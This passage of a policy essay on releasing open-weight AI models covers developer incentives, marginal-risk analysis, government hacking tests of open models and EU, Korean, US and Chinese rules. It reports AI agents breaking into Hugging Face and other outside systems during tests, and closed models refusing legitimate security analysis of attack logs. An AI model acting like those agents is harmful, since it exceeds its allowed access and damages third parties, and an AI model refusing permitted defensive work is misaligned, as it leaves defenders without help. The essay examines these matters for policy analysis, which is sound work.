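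The post adds that Alibaba's announcement promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models but did not mention them for Max. Nothing in this suggests that Alibaba left Max out for safety reasons. Alibaba's own results put Qwen4-Max first on 4 of 16 benchmarks and behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 on the other 12, so it was not obviously more capable than a model Moonshot had just published. A commercial motive is a simpler explanation, since Alibaba cut its input price by 25% and a company that wants customers to rent its model has a reason not to give competing hosts a free copy.

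Keeping the weights private for profit still prevents irreversible harm while it lasts. But it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, and it can end whenever the market changes, as Meta's did. It also doesn't limit use of the hosted service, which Alibaba wants as many people as possible to buy.

Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba made these decisions within about five weeks, and each decided differently, so the leading developers seem less uniform than the government-backed projects. But their decisions are poor evidence that they judge danger independently, because much of the difference comes from what each company sells.

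### When developers act for profit or country

In the original theory, the excess of harmful releases comes entirely from error. Bostrom and colleagues stress that self-interest does not cause it, and that the curse does not arise among people who all agree on a release's value. They cite a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and know one another's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. Real people rarely meet those conditions, but sharing test results should bring their estimates closer.

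This remedy can fail when a developer also wants profit or national prestige. Suppose publication brings it a private gain b, and it counts only a share s of the consequences for the world. It then publishes if

b + s × (estimated value) > 0,

which is the same as an action threshold of −b/s. With a private gain of 0.75 and a share of one half, the threshold is −1.5. The developer will knowingly publish any model that it expects to do less than 1.5 units of harm.

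The table applies this to the harmful release with V* = −1, assuming independent errors. A typical error of zero means all developers know the true value.

| Typical error | One developer, common good | Any of five, common good | One developer, self-interested | Any of five, self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 84% | 99.99% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

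Better information helps developers who care about the common good avoid publishing by mistake. But it makes self-interested developers more likely to publish, since some of them held back only because they overestimated the harm. Once everyone knows the facts, all five self-interested developers want to publish, and the number of developers no longer matters.

Self-interest also changes how a developer responds when others hold back. A public-spirited developer should take their restraint as evidence that its own estimate of the value of release is too high, but a company looking for customers may see an opportunity, since people who want open weights have fewer places to get them. Meta's return to openness fits this description, because most of its large American rivals were keeping their best models closed at the time.

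National motives undermine the assumption that a release is worth the same whoever makes it. A lab that wants Korea to be independent has reason to publish a model weaker than a free Chinese one, because the value lies partly in the model being Korean, whereas a Korean lab that cared only about the world's benefit would have little reason to. So far, national motives have mainly produced redundant releases. They could also make a government keep a model with military uses secret, or publish a risky one to show that its country has caught up.

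Private interests can therefore reduce the risk as well as raise it. If publishing would cost each of five developers 0.5 in lost sales, and they otherwise cared about the common good, their threshold would rise to 0.5, and the chance that at least one makes the harmful release would fall from 58% to 29%.

Developers who gain from publishing need different incentives as well as better information. In the example, a penalty of 0.75 would cancel the private gain and return the threshold to zero. With typical errors of 1, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one of the five would publish, because they would still make honest mistakes. If shared testing also halved those errors, that chance would fall to 11%. Shared testing without the penalty would leave the release almost certain.

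## What a further open release adds to the danger

Developers who publish a strong model often defend the decision by pointing to similar models that people can already download. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss in 2025, and Moonshot did so when it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The defence works if the release has low marginal risk, meaning it adds little to the harm already possible with existing models and tools.

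### Estimating marginal risk

The framework for estimating marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. It has six steps and deals with one kind of misuse at a time.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
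2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Gather evidence of what the open model adds. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond, perhaps by using the model themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

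How much danger a further open release adds depends on the kind of misuse. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had free tools and defenders could run the same searches first. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users can adapt open image models to a particular person and run them on a phone, and the resulting images had already harmed people.

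A simple formula shows how the steps fit together. Suppose N people attempt an attack, each attempt would succeed with probability p if nobody defended against it, and defences stop a share d of those successes. With 0 for the world before the release and 1 for the world after it,

extra successful attacks = N₁p₁(1 − d₁) − N₀p₀(1 − d₀).

If 1,000 people try, p is 10% and defences stop 80% of the resulting attacks, 20 attacks succeed. A new model that raises p to 15% adds 10 successful attacks. But if defenders use the same model to raise the share they stop to 88%, only 18 succeed, two fewer than before the release. If p stays at 10% and defences still stop 80%, a model cheap enough to double the number of people who try adds 20 successful attacks, even though it gives nobody a new ability.

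Within months, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, restated the framework's six steps. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to gpt-oss. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks, tested the result under controlled conditions, and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or closed models.

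Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard shifts with each new release. If each developer publishes a model 5% more dangerous than the best open one, every release looks harmless, but after ten releases the best open model is 63% more dangerous than at the start. Including closed models in the comparison also makes the standard easier to meet, because their developers can monitor and block users. Kapoor and colleagues allow such comparisons but want analysts to check how well those safeguards work.

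Even a sound estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risk against the benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Hacking tests in 2026

Government tests in summer 2026 gave much better evidence for the fourth step than Kapoor and colleagues had. Britain's AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically trained beginner to problems that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

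UK AISI tests models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models, with their outer safeguards off, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

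The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone had given it a way in. Their simulated network has no defenders or alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end, so a well-run company would be much harder to attack.

Open models were further behind at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. The table gives results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine using 41 known flaws, and CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

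| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | 39% |

In the joint British and American test two weeks later, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Z.ai then published GLM-5.3 in August. Axios reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had already judged CyberGym too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.3 still trailed both American models on ExploitBench.

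A more worrying result came in October. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but GLM-5.3, an open model, had some of the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April.

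The 2024 judgement that the marginal risk was low rested on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The first still holds for defenders with access to closed models. The second is much less certain now that an open model can produce a browser exploit for the price of a laptop.

### Biological weapons

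Biological risk is harder to measure, because a model's answer is still many steps from a working weapon. A controlled study can compare people who have only the internet with people who also have a model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. Those studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to a release in 2026.

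In recent tests, the American agency CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was accurate, so a long, confident but wrong answer would count as dangerous. The nonprofit SaferAI assessed ability and put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

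These results suggest that GLM-5.2 can answer many biology questions correctly and will respond to sensitive ones. They don't show whether a beginner would get further in a laboratory with the model than without it. Meta found that Muse Spark crossed the company's "high risk" threshold, so the reassuring results of 2024 may no longer hold. Defending against biological weapons is also slower than repairing software, as Amodei argued.

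### Misuse on record

Open image models had caused clear harm by 2024, but the evidence of harm from hacking is less direct. A security consultant told Axios within days of GLM-5.2's release that people in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions show interest but don't show that anyone had used the model in a successful attack.

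In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects open models like GLM-5.2 to matter more than Mythos because criminals can run them privately and without restrictions. Saxe cites two reports in which Anthropic described attackers using AI agents to break into networks, and expects more such campaigns now that good open models are available. Those attackers used Anthropic's own service, so the company could find and describe them. Nobody can monitor the use of private copies of GLM-5.2 in the same way.

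In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not yet happened, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning applies more strongly to hacking than to biological weapons, because a hacker can use an open model without leaving any sign of it, whereas an epidemic would be noticed even if its origin stayed unclear.

### Did older open models match Mythos?

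Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known test of whether withholding a model keeps a capability from spreading. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Critics such as R Street cite work by the security firms AISLE and Vidoc as proof that older open models could do the same.

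Vidoc Security reports in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* that it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are publicly available but closed. AISLE mostly used open models, but gave them a good deal of help. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE isolated the relevant code and supplied background about how it worked. For OpenBSD, AISLE also told the models to consider what happens when a counter wraps round, which is central to the flaw.

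Another security company, Semgrep, repeated the exercise with less help. The table compares the tests. Semgrep classed two of the models as open, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus.

| Test | Models | Code provided | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | Eight, mostly open | The faulty function, with context | All eight found it | One explained it fully |
| Vidoc | Two closed | The file, in parts chosen by the model | Both found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 in none |
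| Semgrep, whole file | Three closed, two open | The file, without hints | GPT-5.4 in 2 of 8 runs | Qwen in 1 of 8, incompletely |
| Semgrep, one function | The same five | The faulty function | All closed models in 8 of 8, Qwen in 7 of 8 | Mostly partial explanations |

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) concludes that finding an unknown flaw is far harder than recognising one that someone else has located. But the results also support part of AISLE's case, that the software around a model matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, in which the model first divided the file into parts and then examined each one. An attacker could set up a similar search with an open model.

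Such a search would also produce many false alarms. AISLE gave the models it tested the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only the larger gpt-oss model recognised the fix in all three runs. The smaller gpt-oss, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time. By contrast, outside firms checked 1,900 of Mythos's 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 90.8% of those they checked, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

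None of the three companies tried to reproduce Mythos's exploits. AISLE asked its models how to fit a 1,000-byte attack into a space of about 300 bytes. Several suggested plausible approaches, but none matched Mythos's solution, and AISLE did not test whether the approaches worked. The companies' tests therefore left out what worried Anthropic most, which was Mythos's ability to combine weaknesses into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

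Epoch AI's June review of the evidence also distinguished between exploiting flaws and finding them. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was ahead in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

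AISLE later pointed to its record of finding new flaws in curl and other well-tested software. That record is good evidence that AISLE's product works, but the product uses many models, including closed ones, so the record doesn't show what open models could do alone. All three companies sell tools for finding software flaws. AISLE and Vidoc benefit if customers believe they don't need the best model, and Semgrep recommends combining models with the kind of conventional code scanning it sells.

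The comparisons therefore support only the claim that, in April 2026, open models could recognise some of the flaws Mythos had found once someone had located the right code. So withholding Mythos did not keep that skill from attackers, though it did deny them the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, at least until open models such as GLM-5.3 began to acquire it.

### The Hugging Face breach

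The strongest evidence that open models help defenders comes from an attack by closed models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later said that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, was responsible for the attack, which happened during testing (Fortune, 2026).

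After Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the attackers had done. Closed models refused the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

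Other defenders have run into the same problem. One security specialist told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models' safeguards increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic offer less restricted models to approved security teams, which could prevent this, but a company would need approval before an attack began and would still have to send its data to the provider. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. One incident cannot show how often having an open model changes the outcome, and few companies have as much AI expertise as Hugging Face.

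Defenders also benefit from the lag between closed and open models, which gives them time to repair software before attackers can download models with the same abilities. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, software maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws and published 97 fixes. Anthropic blamed the slow pace on a shortage of people to check the findings. A lag of several months protects only those who can repair their software and install the updates in that time.

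### Making an open release safer

Users can remove a published model's refusals, so safer release depends on limiting what the model can do. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro removed only a small part of its gain in hacking skill.

Filtering is probably a better fit for biology than for hacking. Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. A developer can't filter out those general abilities without making the model less useful. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is narrower, and most customers wouldn't notice if it were missing.

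A filtered model can still read a scientific paper that a user gives it, and a skilled group can train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who lack the expertise to find the right material, who are also the people a powerful model would otherwise help most.

Researchers are also trying to remove dangerous knowledge from models after training (unlearning) and to design models that resist tampering. Özcan and colleagues note that critics have found such methods easy to circumvent or damaging to useful abilities, but they think it is too early to dismiss them. They also recommend defences outside the model, such as stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would work whichever model an attacker used.

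Staged release can reveal a danger before publication but doesn't by itself reduce it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two weeks of testing with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may be long enough to discover that a model can write browser exploits but too short for the world to prepare for them.

### When a lagging release adds danger

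A developer months behind the frontier can still give attackers a new capability by releasing a model that outperforms every existing open model at a harmful task. Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models in July, but it got six steps further in the simulated network attack than any other open model the two institutes had tested. A model with a low overall score could also surpass other open models in a narrower field if its developer trained it on specialised data.

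Weak safeguards add danger mainly when a release is the first to offer an ability outside a monitored service. The open model GLM-5.2 had hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic can close the account of anyone who abuses Opus. If two open models are equally capable, an attacker saves only a little effort by using the one that refuses less.

Lower cost can increase the number of attempted attacks even when nobody gains a new ability. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, $1,000 would cover 80 tasks with the closed model and more than 3,500 with the open one. For an attacker who tries thousands of targets and needs only a few to be vulnerable, the lower cost could matter more than a better model.

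A later open model can also reach people who could not run the earlier ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. A national model might also write more convincing scams in a language that existing models handle badly.

Based on current evidence, general-purpose models from middle powers add little to the danger of hacking, but there is much less evidence about biology. Before South Korea's developers publish their planned cybersecurity model, they would need to compare how well it and GLM-5.3 write exploits when both models' refusals are removed.

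## Laws that limit a single developer

South Korean law does not require the country's developers to compare their planned cybersecurity model with GLM-5.3 before publishing it. The law's duty to assess risks applies only to models trained with far more computation than these developers are likely to use. The European Union's rules are stricter and also cover foreign companies, but they leave the release decision to the developer.

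### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act sets one group of duties for almost every sizeable general-purpose model and a stricter group for the most capable ones. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the organisation that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

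The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. It may seek an exemption by arguing that its model is weaker than expected for the computation used, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. Providers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

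The act exempts open-source models from only some of its requirements. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a provider that publishes its weights under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and models with systemic risk are not exempt. A licence that bans commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify, according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The licences of Mistral's Large 2 and Cohere's Command A would therefore not qualify, while the Apache 2.0 licence of SK Telecom's models would.

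### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Providers can show that they meet the stricter duties by following a Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but Meta had not signed by May 2026, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A signatory to the Code of Practice defines levels of risk in a safety framework, justifies which ones it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) adds that the signatory must leave a safety margin for abilities that tests missed and for ways around the safeguards. For open weights, that should mean judging the model as if users had already removed its refusals. The signatory must finalize the framework at least two weeks before launch and send the Commission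 a report on the model before release.

The Commission doesn't have to approve the release, however. Two signatories could follow the code and reach opposite decisions about equivalent models, because each sets its own limit. The code may still weaken the unilateralist's curse among developers who care about the common good by making their estimates more accurate.

### What Brussels can order after publication

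*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Christoph puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could work as quickly against a hosted model as the American directive did against Fable 5.

Once the weights are public, a provider can take down its own download page, stop hosting the model and cancel later versions, but it cannot retrieve the copies. Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the people who hold them. The July open letter, which Microsoft (2026) also published, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

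Most modified models also fall outside the rules. The Commission treats someone who alters a model as a new provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who shares an altered copy normally has none of these duties, although other laws may apply. Most national projects that adapt a base model are exempt for the same reason.

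The EU's influence over open weights therefore depends mainly on what a developer does before publishing and how much it fears a fine. A €15 million fine would use up roughly all the money the Korean start-up Motif has raised, but it would matter little to a developer with no European assets or customers.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it intends to start with technical discussions and use the formal powers if the discussions are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received a request, according to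 Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026).

Several AI agents broke into outside systems during tests that summer, including the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. On 11 September a spokesman for the Commission said it could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was still gathering information. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

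These incidents exposed a gap in the act, which generally exempts tests done before a model's release (New York Times, summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act can cover a model even if the company never releases it publicly. The Commission's guidance partly supports this, since it counts a model as on the market if a company relies on it internally to provide a service. The gap matters less for open weights, because offering a model for download in the EU normally puts it on the market.

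Staffing is a more serious limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, and the October newsletter put the AI safety unit at about 40. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. In November, it and other groups pointed out in an open letter that whether the strictest duties apply depends on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the amount of computation.

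### Does A.X K1 reach the threshold?

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Each of them takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. SK Telecom's A.X K1 uses 33 billion parameters at a time, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its total is therefore

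6 × 33×10^9 × 10×10^12 ≈ 2×10^24,

or a fifth of the EU's presumption.

The hardware provides a rough check on the estimate. SK Telecom's 1,024 to 1,536 chips each have a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, they could have done between 6×10^24 and 10×10^24 operations in the 73 days of training. Large training runs typically achieve well under half of the top speed, so the estimate is plausible.

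A.X K1 therefore falls in the lower tier unless the Commission designates it. Since the model also has a free licence, SK Telecom's main duties in the EU are a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Neither would reveal whether the model could help someone attack a network or make a virus.

The model would have needed about 50 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Mistral's Large 4, which uses roughly 50 billion parameters at a time, would reach it with 33 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, so Large 4 could well be in the upper tier.

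### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold lets a regulator find out about a model before anyone has measured its abilities, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and it gets less accurate as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could use about 4×10^23 operations to match the ability of a model trained with 10^25 in late 2023.

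Faster chips and larger budgets are pushing more models over the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had made reviewing it a priority for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the threshold in the act was still 10^25 in late July. Raising it would exempt more of the ordinary models from the stricter duties, but it would also exempt capable models that were trained more efficiently.

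Specialised training might also make a model much better at hacking without bringing it noticeably closer to the threshold. For example, if SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on another trillion tokens of security data, this would add only 2×10^23 operations, bringing the total to 2.2×10^24. Distillation can have a similar effect, because most of the computation behind the student model's abilities went into training its teacher.

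The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to catch such cases, but the Commission must first learn of the danger. If a small developer did not report its model, the Commission might find out only when the weights appeared online. A narrow model might also not meet the legal test for designation, which compares it with the most advanced models. A model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at everything else could be dangerous without clearly matching them.

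### South Korea and the other middle powers

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply only to advanced systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

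A.X K1 used about 2% of that computation. Running at 30% of its chips' top speed, the largest cluster SK Telecom used for it would take about seven years to reach 10^26. The newer Korean models may have used more, but given the contest's budgets, probably none came close. Even if one reached the threshold, the maximum fine under the act is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry's subsidies give it more influence over these developers than the law does.

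Several other middle powers have no known binding rule on releasing a powerful model. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law has no penalties. India's November 2025 guidelines rely mainly on voluntary measures, and Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025. Switzerland is outside the EU and the United Arab Emirates has no comparable law, so the Swiss model Apertus and the Emirati model K2-Think have been subject to European rules only because people in the EU can download them.

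### American rules on published weights

US federal law does not generally require a licence to release a model. California's SB 53 covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, before deploying a new model, a report on its risks, but the law does not forbid the release. Huxiu notes that SB 53 also counts computation from later retraining, and that an Illinois law also covers development, although the main disclosure duties still begin with deployment.

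Export controls are poorly suited to restricting open weights because they generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to sell its model's weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule on 13 May 2025, as the online essay *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts.

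In 2026 the debate turned to foreign models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish weights, according to SiliconANGLE. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several of them to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from their models without a licence. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that some Chinese technology companies would almost certainly be added to the list.

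Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on models that fail safety tests could work even after the models are published, because most users depend on download sites such as Hugging Face or on American cloud companies. The argument is most convincing for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because few criminals own enough chips to run them. A small model that runs on one chip would be much harder to suppress, and a foreign host could keep offering models of either size.

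Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes banning Chinese models, arguing that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. A ban based on nationality would also remove harmless Chinese models that American defenders use, as Hugging Face did in July, and would not cover a dangerous model from France or South Korea.

### China's draft export controls

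China's domestic AI rules mainly cover services offered to the public. Under measures from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering people in mainland China a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The measures do not apply to developers that offer no such service, and they focus mainly on illegal content.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until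 the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

Technology that is already public is exempt because a government can't recall it. The simplified licence could matter more, because if it applies to new weights, Beijing could stop a release before publication. Neither the EU nor the United States routinely does this. The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, but it could also refuse a licence to protect a commercial or military lead.

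Strict rules in China would also make new developers in other countries more important, because the next company to publish a given capability might face no comparable rules.

The table summarises the main rules and applies them to A.X K1.

| Rule | Models or services covered | Main duty before release | Does it cover A.X K1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Usually above 10^23 operations | Copyright policy and data summary | Yes |
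| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25, or designated | Assess and reduce serious risks | No, unless designated |
| South Korea, safety duties | Above 10^26, with further conditions | Assess and reduce risks | No |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Safety framework and risk report for large companies | No |
| China, 2023 measures | Public services in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for some services | Only if offered there |

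### The curse among states

Even a strict national law binds only the developers it can reach. Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no international law exists, deferring to national laws would "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations". The country with the most favorable view of a release is the most likely to allow it, and weights published there are available everywhere.

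National laws can still help by reducing the number of separate decisions. With nine independent developers, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release with V* = −1 is 79%. If the United States, China and the EU each made one decision for all their developers, the chance would fall to 40%, assuming these decisions were independent and as error-prone as a single developer's. A fourth state that regulated in the same way would raise it to 50%. If the fourth state instead had no rule and three capable developers, each would decide separately, bringing the total to six decisions and the chance to 65%.

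States may also accept some harm in return for prestige or investment. If one of the three regulators does so, and so has a threshold of −1, the chance rises from 40% to 65%. A developer refused at home could also move to a country with a more permissive government.

### How far a large market reaches

The counter-argument is that a country with a large market can impose its rules on developers elsewhere. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so for Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion. A company that wants European customers has a strong reason to test its model to European standards, and those tests benefit users everywhere.

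Laws that limit a single developer could have a large effect in the model. If every developer needed permission from the same regulator, the harmful release would go ahead at most 16% of the time, however many developers or states there were. That regulator would also block 31% of beneficial releases worth +0.5. If two large markets could each refuse permission independently, they would block 52% of these, because the more pessimistic regulator would decide.

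The EU does not currently exercise that kind of control. Its rules require developers abroad to follow a procedure, but each developer still decides which risks are acceptable. A developer can also largely avoid the rules by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. A company that then integrates the model into a product for Europeans takes on the provider's duties, but anyone else can still copy the model file.

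Mistral would lose much of its business if it left the European market, and Google or Amazon would lose a great deal too. But a state-backed laboratory that publishes free weights to support its country's language or raise the country's standing might lose almost nothing.

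## Agreements that would share the decision

National laws don't cover some developers, so developers or governments could instead agree to share the decision about whether to release a model. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways for a group to avoid the unilateralist's curse.

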